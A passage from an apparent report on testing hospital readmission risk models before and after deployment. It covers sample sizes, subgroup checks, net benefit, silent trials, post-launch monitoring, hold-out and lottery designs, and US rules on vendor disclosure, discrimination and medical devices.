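The underlying rate could therefore be between about 16% and 21%. For 100 patients with the same rate, the margin is 7.6 points, so the range is 11% to 26%.

A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. At a readmission rate of 18.5%, that means about 540 or 1,080 discharges. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that such rules are only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predicted risks are spread. In their method, researchers:

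1. Decide how narrow the 95% confidence interval should be for each measure of performance.
2. Assume a base rate, an AUC, a level of calibration and a distribution of predicted risks, usually taken from earlier studies of the model.
3. Calculate the number of patients each measure needs, and use the largest.

The paper's example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate, an outcome that affected 43%. Estimating the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes required 423 patients, the AUC 347 and the calibration slope 949, so the study needed the largest number, 949. If 5% of patients had missing data, it would have to recruit 999. Anyone reusing the paper's sample code should check it first, because it sets the width of the ratio's confidence interval at 0.12 instead of the 0.22 given in the text. By the same formula, a width of 0.12 would require about 1,400 patients.

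The table applies the same formulas and target widths to a readmission model. It assumes a readmission rate of 18.5%, perfect calibration, and log-odds that follow bell curves of equal width for patients who return and those who don't. Riley and colleagues call the bell-curve assumption a last resort, so a hospital should use its model's actual predictions if it can.

| Measure | Assumed value | 95% interval with 1,000 discharges | Target width | Discharges needed |
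|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/predicted readmissions | 1.00 | 0.88–1.14 | 0.22 | 1,400 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.10 | 690 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.77–1.23 | 0.30 | 2,450 |

A thousand discharges are therefore plenty for estimating the AUC and nearly enough for the average risk, but they give little information about the calibration slope, which shows whether high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Measures that depend on a cut-off, such as sensitivity, tend to need fewer patients than the slope, as *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* found in its COVID-19 example.

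A hospital that can't collect data on 2,450 discharges can calculate in advance how precise its results will be with a smaller sample. It should concentrate on predicted risks near its cut-off, where an error changes who gets a call. For example, if it has 1,000 patients and 250 of them have predicted risks close to 20%, it can measure that group's actual readmission rate to within about 5 percentage points.

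A hospital may also want to know how likely its check is to detect a poorly calibrated model. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) covers sample sizes for detecting a difference from a target value as well as for precision. By a standard formula, if the model predicts 15% on average and the true rate is 18.5%, the hospital needs about 860 discharges for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 200 discharges, the test would usually miss the difference, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the model was well calibrated. The pass mark therefore requires the whole interval to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. With 1,000 discharges, the observed number of readmissions has to be within about 9% of the predicted number to pass.

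Moons and colleagues ask whether researchers tested the model on patients with the real mix of outcomes. If half the patients in the test were readmitted, a flag with 32% sensitivity and 83% specificity appears to have a positive predictive value of 65%. At a hospital where 18.5% of patients are readmitted, the same flag's positive predictive value would be 30%.

A test result applies only to the patients and period it covers, so a model that passes will need testing again. "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" makes this argument. If the model fails, the hospital can correct it, starting with the average predicted risk, and then needs to test it again on new patients.

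### Testing groups of patients

Among the hospital's 1,000 discharges, 100 patients might have no insurance. Even if the model worked as well for them as for other patients, the interval for the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions would run from 0.66 to 1.51, and the interval for an AUC of 0.70 would run from 0.57 to 0.83. These intervals are too wide to distinguish an excellent model from a harmful one. A group needs about 340 patients before even a perfectly calibrated model can be expected to meet the pass mark.

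The hospital should record smaller groups as untested, not as passed. To get enough data to test them, it can add earlier years, though care may have changed since, or keep collecting during the silent run. To estimate the readmission rate of uninsured patients to within 2.4 percentage points, it would need 1,000 uninsured patients, or 10,000 discharges in all. Until it has enough data, staff can keep referring patients in that group by judgment, whatever their score.

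Choosing the patient groups beforehand stops a hospital from searching through dozens until it finds one that looks bad by chance. The list should include insurance, race, language, housing if recorded, age and discharge destination. The hospital can report calibration and error rates for each group. In Taiwan, for example, Po and colleagues found an AUC of 0.861 for patients under 65 and 0.751 for older patients, who are often the main target of follow-up programs.

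### Net benefit and simpler rules

A model can pass all these tests and still be no better than what the hospital already does. Net benefit allows a comparison between rules that flag different numbers of patients. For a threshold t, it is:

net benefit = (flagged patients who return / all patients) − (flagged patients who don't return / all patients) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, t / (1 − t) is 0.25, so the hospital is treating one unnecessary call as a quarter as bad as missing a patient who will return. It is willing to make five calls to reach one such patient. The table uses 1,000 invented discharges, 185 of them followed by a readmission.

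| Rule | Flagged | Flagged patients who return | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 1,000 | 185 | −0.019 |
| Flag 200 at random | 200 | 37 | −0.004 |
| Flag 200 by number of earlier admissions | 200 | 50 | 0.013 |
| Flag 200 by the model | 200 | 60 | 0.025 |

For the model, the calculation is 60/1,000 − (140/1,000 × 0.25) = 0.060 − 0.035 = 0.025. This is equivalent to finding 25 patients who will return per 1,000 discharges, with no unnecessary calls. For flagging everyone, it is 0.185 − (0.815 × 0.25) = −0.019. This is worse than flagging nobody because, at this threshold, the 815 unnecessary calls outweigh the 185 useful ones.

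With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval around the model's 0.025 runs from about 0.009 to 0.041, which excludes zero but includes the simple rule's 0.013. Comparing the model and the simple rule on the same patients is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, but it may still not show that the model is better. In that case the simple rule is the sensible choice, since it costs almost nothing to run and staff can see how it works.

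If the number of places is fixed, net benefit ranks the rules in the same order as a count of returning patients, as the last three rows show (37, 50 and 60). Net benefit is more useful when the hospital hasn't yet decided how many places to fund.

Current practice can be easy to improve on. The hospital in Taiwan already had a rule for flagging high-risk patients, with an AUC of 0.527. Of the 4,817 patients it flagged in 2018, 24.5% returned, compared with 19.6% of those it didn't flag. The top two tiers of Po and colleagues' model contained nearly as many patients, 4,690, and 54% of them returned. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit works out to 0.013 for the old rule, 0.009 for flagging everyone and 0.095 for the two tiers. Planned returns probably account for much of the model's lead, so a fair comparison would exclude them for both the rule and the model.

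Net benefit counts each flagged patient who would return as equally valuable, which is correct only if follow-up works equally well for all of them. The threshold itself depends on how well follow-up works:

threshold = cost of a place / (relative reduction in risk × cost of a readmission)

If a follow-up place costs $600, a readmission costs $15,000 and follow-up lowers readmission risk by a relative 20%, the threshold is 600 / (0.20 × 15,000) = 20%. If the relative reduction is only 10%, the threshold is 40%. Using one threshold for all patients therefore assumes that follow-up lowers risk by the same proportion for each of them.

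If follow-up prevents only 5% of the 60 readmissions expected among the 200 patients the model flags, it averts 3. Another rule might flag 200 patients at moderate risk, 44 of whom would be readmitted. That rule's net benefit is only 0.005, but if follow-up prevents 20% of those readmissions, it averts about 9.

### The silent run

In a silent run, the model scores current patients, but the staff who care for them don't see the scores. This tests whether the software finds the right patients and produces a score on time, which can't be determined from past data. Usual care continues, so the risk to patients is low.

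Hospitals have no formal guidelines for running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was happening to patients on the wards. An international project called CANAIRI is preparing guidelines, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

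Published silent trials vary in length. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted children's length of stay and researchers reviewed its results each month. The trial covered 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. With that many admissions, a monthly readmission rate of 18.5% would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so a single month's results would reveal broken software but not a modest loss of accuracy.

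Another hospital group silently tested a model for identifying patients likely to die within 60 days. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* reports that, during the 12-week test, a daily email listed patients above the threshold and a sample below it. A hospital doctor judged 74 of the 95 reviewed patients likely to benefit from supportive care. This kind of review tests whether a flag makes clinical sense, which an AUC doesn't measure.

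Problems still appeared after launch. Over nine months, the software detected 49,785 admissions but made 41,728 predictions, so 16% of admissions had none. Of 104 high-risk predictions, 27 came at the wrong time or for the wrong patients, including 11 for people wrongly recorded as inpatients. If a readmission model failed to score 16% of 1,000 patients, and those patients had average risk, about 30 of the 185 readmissions would occur among patients without a score. An AUC calculated only on scored patients would not reflect those missed readmissions.

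Staff should begin a readmission model's silent run by counting every eligible discharge, including those without a score. They can recalculate each score a month later from the completed record. If the live and recalculated scores differ, some data arrived late or changed. If the scores match but the predictions are wrong, the cause is more likely to be the model or a change in patients or care.

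A hospital with 500 discharges a month needs about five months to collect 2,450. It then has to wait 30 days for the last outcomes, and longer for data on readmissions to other hospitals. The run also shows how much the workload will vary from week to week. If the model flags 20% of about 115 discharges a week, the average is 23 flags, but the weekly count can range from 15 to 31 by chance.

### Rehearsal, ownership and a stopping rule

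Po and colleagues recommend measuring alert burden and override rates before clinicians see any scores. But staff can't override scores they haven't seen, so a hospital needs a separate rehearsal. Nurses on one ward could review flags for recent patients, decide what they would have done, and then call a few dozen current patients chosen by the existing method.

The rehearsal measures whether flagged patients get help. At half an hour each, including failed attempts and notes, 200 calls take 100 hours of nursing time. If nurses reach only 65% of flagged patients, 130 get a call. If the patients at highest risk are also the hardest to reach, fewer than 39 of the 60 flagged patients who will be readmitted get help, and a better model wouldn't change that. The hospital could instead see patients before they leave.

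The hospital then has to make someone responsible for the score. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health systems oversee such tools, found that studies repeatedly recommend clear ownership and a plan for retiring models, but it found little direct evidence of how organizations do either. A reasonable arrangement is to name one clinician with the authority to switch the score off and one analyst to monitor the data. They also need a fallback, such as the simple rule from the earlier comparison, so that patients still get follow-up when the score is off.

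Some events should pause the score automatically, such as a week in which more than 5% of discharges have no score, a new model version from the vendor, or a change to the record system that affects an input. Rules based on readmission rates need more care. If the hospital compares each month's readmission rate with 95% limits, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Limits of three standard errors reduce that chance to about 3%. With 500 discharges a month and a usual rate of 18.5%, those limits are roughly 13% and 24%, so the rule will catch only large changes quickly.

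Waiting 30 days for outcomes delays any warning. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival in place of 30-day survival. For readmissions, a hospital could count returns within seven days, which made up 47% of 30-day readmissions at the Mayo Clinic. With a similar share, the hospital would get its warning about three weeks sooner, but from about half as many events.

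### Monitoring a score that changes outcomes

Once staff act on a score, patient outcomes no longer show how accurate it is. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with 30-day readmission. If clinicians trust the score, they tend to give follow-up to patients with high predicted risks, and effective follow-up prevents some of the predicted readmissions.

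In the invented hospital, the model flags 200 patients and correctly predicts that 60 will return without help. Of the other 800, 125 return.

| Effect of follow-up | Readmitted among 200 flagged | Readmitted among 800 others | Observed/predicted among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15.6% | 1.0 |
| Prevents 20% | 24% | 15.6% | 0.8 |
| Prevents 50% | 15% | 15.6% | 0.5 |

In the last row, the program works very well, but the flag looks worthless because flagged patients return no more often than anyone else. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* shows the same effect in simulations based on a published model. The researchers let the model's alerts trigger extra treatments and varied how often this happened and how well the treatments worked. The measured AUC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model hadn't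 changed.

If the hospital lowers its predictions to match, patients can lose follow-up that was working. For example, multiplying high risks by 0.8 to match the second row would cut a score of 24% to 19.2%, below the 20% threshold. Patients can lose follow-up in the same way when a hospital retrains a model on treated patients.

Good accuracy figures after launch can also mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that a worse AUC can be a sign of benefit. If nurses responded to high scores by sending worried patients back to the emergency department, readmissions among flagged patients would stay high and the model would look accurate.

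The hospital has to plan before launch for the score's effect on the outcomes it predicts, because it may be unable to work out later what patients' risks would have been without the score. In Scotland, general practitioners could already see a score for the risk of an emergency admission within a year when researchers were developing a new version. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that observed risks may therefore be lower than they would be without the score.

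The easiest remedy is to monitor the score only in patients who get no follow-up. This works reasonably well for low scores, but it leaves out the high-scoring patients the program is meant to help. Flagged patients whom nurses couldn't reach are a poor substitute, because people without a working phone may have a higher risk than others with the same score.

Statistical adjustment is meant to correct for such differences by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones, which can produce an unbiased estimate of the model's performance. It needs no change to patients' care, but the record must contain every important reason why some patients got follow-up and others didn't. It also fails if every flagged patient gets a call, because then there is nobody to compare them with. Comparing patients just above and below a cut-off, as Kaiser's researchers did, avoids some of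 these problems but applies only to risks near the cut-off.

A hold-out set gives stronger evidence. The hospital randomly chooses some patients who get no score, and staff care for them as they did before. Their outcomes show whether the model is still accurate and provide data for retraining it that the score hasn't influenced. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses the ethical problems, including informed consent, truthfulness toward patients, and whether doctors are genuinely uncertain whether the score helps.

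If the hospital holds out 10% of 1,000 discharges, it doesn't flag about 20 patients it otherwise would, and 6 of them return. If follow-up prevents 20% of readmissions, the hold-out causes about one extra readmission. But 20 patients are far too few to check the model, because the margin of error is 20 percentage points. After 12,000 discharges there would be 240 such patients, and the margin would be about 6 points.

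A lottery is easier to justify when places are scarce, because the hospital makes just as many calls with or without one. Suppose that, of every 1,000 patients discharged, 300 are eligible for 200 follow-up places. The hospital gives 100 places to the patients at highest risk and allocates the other 100 by lottery among the remaining 200 patients. If the upper half of those 200 have an average risk of 24% and the lower half 22%, the lottery reaches, on average, one fewer patient who would be readmitted without follow-up than ranking would. If follow-up prevents a fifth of readmissions, the lottery leads to about 0.2 more readmissions per 1,000 discharges.

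The lottery lets the hospital test the predicted risks separately from the effect of follow-up, which is hard to do with the other methods. Readmissions among patients who lose the draw show whether the predicted risks are right without follow-up, and the difference in readmissions between winners and losers shows how well follow-up works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the readmission rate from 23% to 18.4%, the hospital needs about 1,200 patients in each group, which takes about 12,000 discharges. A hospital with 500 discharges a month would need two years, so several small hospitals might share one lottery design and pool their results.

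Because all 100 patients at the top of the list get follow-up, the hospital can't learn what their risk would be without it, or whether it helps them, unless it includes some of them in the lottery. There is a reasonable case for including them, since Kaiser's estimates suggested that the benefit may be close to zero for patients at very high risk. If the hospital later retrains the model, it can use patients who never qualified for a place and those who lost the lottery, giving each patient who lost a weight of 2 to also represent one who won.

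## Who must test these models, and who can

As of early December 2026, no federal rule explicitly required a US hospital to test a readmission model on its own patients before using it. Federal rules did cover what software vendors disclose about such a model, whether a hospital discriminates by using it, and whether the model is a medical device.

### What vendors have to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic record software. Its HTI-1 rule requires vendors to disclose information about any predictive tool they supply with certified software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of such a tool, which covers models that "derive relationships from training data"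 and produce a prediction. A vendor's readmission score fits this definition.

Vendors have had to make 31 "source attributes" available since January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performs. The list also includes accuracy on outside data and on the hospital's own data, but the rule doesn't require a test at each hospital, and a vendor can state that it has no such information. The vendor's duty doesn't cover a model that a hospital builds for itself.

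In October 2026, ONC published another rule, HTI-5, that repeals these requirements, so vendors will no longer have to disclose the attributes or manage the risks of their predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. Until then, a hospital that uses a vendor's score can still ask for the disclosure and save a copy. Afterwards, it will have to negotiate for the same information.

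ONC originally planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removes only 14. ONC still kept the repeal of the AI disclosures, although most public comments on the repeal opposed it.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first argument is weak for a readmission score, because an analyst deciding whether to buy the model needs to know whether its training data came from patients like the hospital's own, even though a nurse making follow-up calls has little use for that information. Some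 commenters made this point about hospitals' purchasing and safety teams.

The third argument also has a problem, because the repeal leaves hospitals with less information for complying with the nondiscrimination rule, which still applies to them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had presented the disclosures as information that could help clinicians comply.

### The duty not to discriminate

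Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. It applies to providers that receive Medicare funds (Ballard Spahr, 2025), so nearly every hospital has to comply. In 2024, HHS added a section on "patient care decision support tools" to its Section 1557 regulations, which took full effect on May 1, 2025.

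The definition of these tools is broad. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists risk assessment tools among those covered, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that paper flowcharts are included. The definition therefore covers both a LACE score that a nurse adds up by hand and a neural network, if the result affects who gets a follow-up call.

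A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to find the tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Ballard Spahr summarizes this as a duty to review tools for potential bias. The rule doesn't specify a statistical test, sample size or maximum error, and it doesn't require the review to use the hospital's own patients. Comparing predicted and observed readmissions in each group would be good evidence of reasonable effort, but a hospital might satisfy the rule in another way.

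Hospitals' duty to look for risky tools depends on a model's inputs, which are a poor guide to its errors. The heart failure model that Singh and colleagues moved between hospitals uses age, sex and race, so a hospital would have to identify it. LACE and the HOSPITAL score use none of the three, so a hospital could reasonably leave them off its list, even though the Maryland and Florida data show that their error rates differ by race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to both scores.

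Housing, income and insurance are not among the six characteristics either. If an imported model underestimates homeless patients' risk of readmission, the rule applies only to the extent that the error also correlates with race, disability or another listed characteristic. The rule therefore addresses the differences most likely to make a model fail at a safety-net hospital only indirectly, if at all.

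What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and resources, so HHS expects more from a large hospital with its own information technology department than from a small one. The lower standard is fair to a county hospital with two analysts, but it gives the hospital's patients less protection from a bad score.

A federal court struck down the 2024 regulations' provisions on gender identity but not the section on decision tools, so the duty survived. LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* reports that HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce the provisions the court had struck down. Hospitals may not get much help in complying with the duty, however. Around the time of the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology pointed to changing policy priorities, a major reorganization of HHS and the removal of several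 online compliance resources.

### When a score is a medical device

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for a hospital's administrative support, including "population health management". It also excludes software that supports a health professional's decisions, if it doesn't analyze medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

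LACE easily meets the second exclusion, since anyone can check its four numbers. A random forest with 70 inputs may not, because a doctor can't retrace how hundreds of trees produced a readmission risk of 28%. But if the hospital uses the score only to decide whom to call first, there is a good case that the first exclusion applies. Most readmission scores are probably outside FDA review under one exclusion or the other. The case for regulating a score would be stronger if the vendor intended doctors to rely on it in deciding whether a patient is safe to go home.

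FDA review wouldn't replace a local test. The agency examines the manufacturer's evidence and doesn't generally require each hospital that buys a device to repeat the validation on its own patients.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance encourages hospitals to ask how a tool was validated, assess it for bias, and keep monitoring it after launch. A hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring this guidance.

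| Rule or guidance | Vendor's readmission score | Hospital's own score | Test on local patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 disclosures, until December 28, 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Not required |
| Section 1557 | Covered if it affects care | Covered if it affects care | Not explicitly required |
| FDA device rules | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not required of each hospital |
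| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Covered | Covered | Encouraged |

### How many hospitals test their models

Many hospitals test models without being required to. The best-known figures come from Nong and colleagues (2025), whose *Health Affairs* paper analyzed a 2023 national survey. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. As shares of all hospitals, that is about 40% for accuracy and about 29% for bias.

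Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. The survey doesn't report safety-net hospitals as a separate group, but many of them have low margins, so they probably test less than average. But a large public hospital with ties to a medical school may have researchers who can test models even when the hospital is short of money.

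79% of the hospitals that used models got at least some of them from their record software vendor. The repeal of HTI-1's disclosure requirements affects these hospitals most. A hospital with no analyst could at least read what the vendor reported about accuracy, but that information may soon be unavailable.

Federal survey figures for 2024 are higher. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, roughly four in five had evaluated it for accuracy and three in four for bias. Independent hospitals still used it much less than hospitals in larger systems. Some of the rise in testing may be real, since the HTI-1 and Section 1557 deadlines were approaching. But both surveys rely on self-reports, and a "yes" can mean anything from a full validation to one analyst's look at a few hundred records. Neither survey shows how many hospitals tested a readmission model, or how many stopped using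 a model that failed.

### Sharing the work

Zuckerberg San Francisco General has started a collaboration to share AI tools among safety-net hospitals. In Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* (2025), the cardiologist Lucas Zier says the collaboration is meant for health systems like Parkland in Dallas and Grady in Atlanta. He says San Francisco could afford to build its tools because a foundation and the University of California, San Francisco, supported it, and that most safety-net systems lack such support.

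The savings might not carry over either. San Francisco spent about $1 million on development and had about $1.2 million a year in performance payments at stake. A hospital whose only incentive was an average Medicare readmission penalty, about $240,000 a year on $50 million in payments, would need over four years to recover $1 million, even if the tools eliminated the penalty. Sharing the cost among four hospitals would cut that to about one year.

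In August 2025, Zier described the collaboration as "very much in its inception". Its main project was a generative AI tool, somewhat like a virtual social worker, rather than a readmission model. The interview mentions no test of San Francisco's readmission model at another hospital. Even if San Francisco's readmission tool caused the improvements there, as Zier believes, that wouldn't show that the model's predicted risks are correct in Dallas or Atlanta.

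Yesil (2026), in *Scaling Safety-Net AI Beyond Single Hospitals*, reports that a commercial licensing deal from October 2026 will make five predictive tools developed for Dallas County's safety-net patients available to health systems across the country. The tools include models for sepsis, hospital violence and readmissions of children with asthma, but the article doesn't mention a readmission model for adults. Yesil doesn't name the developer or the licensee.

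The only result in Yesil's account is that the tools have flagged nearly 3 million at-risk people since 2019. This figure measures use and does not show how many of the flags were right. It also exceeds Dallas County's population of about 2.6 million, so it may count some people more than once or include people from elsewhere. The account gives no AUC or calibration figures from any hospital outside Dallas, but Yesil advises buyers to revalidate the tools on their own patients and keep recalibrating them.

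These tools would also often move in the opposite direction from most models that safety-net hospitals buy. Training on safety-net patients could help at another safety-net hospital, particularly if the developers recorded housing and other social risk factors. But Dallas has its own mix of patients, its own clinics and a state Medicaid program that covers few adults, so a hospital in San Francisco or Boston can't assume its patients face the same risks.

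With HTI-1's disclosures ending, a hospital's contract is the main way to get evidence from a vendor. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. A small hospital has little bargaining power, but safety-net hospitals buying together could ask for more, such as the model's results at each hospital already using it.

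Medicare's experience as a buyer shows why such records are useful. In WISeR, its pilot of AI-assisted approval of treatments, the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors within three months. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not, which can be calculated only with a record of both decisions. This isn't an error rate, since the software may be designed to leave doubtful cases to people. A hospital could likewise record which patients its nurses add to or remove from the model's list.

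Hospitals can save work by sharing input definitions, analysis code and a statistician, but they have to be more careful about pooling results. Suppose four hospitals each have 100 uninsured patients, and a model predicts 20 readmissions at each. If 14 patients return at two of the hospitals and 26 at the other two, the pooled total is 80, exactly as predicted. The model would look perfectly calibrated for uninsured patients, although its predictions may be much too high at two hospitals and much too low at the others. With only 100 patients each, none of the hospitals could tell whether its difference from the prediction was model error or chance. A shared test should therefore report each hospital's results separately and run long enough for each to collect sufficient evidence of its own.
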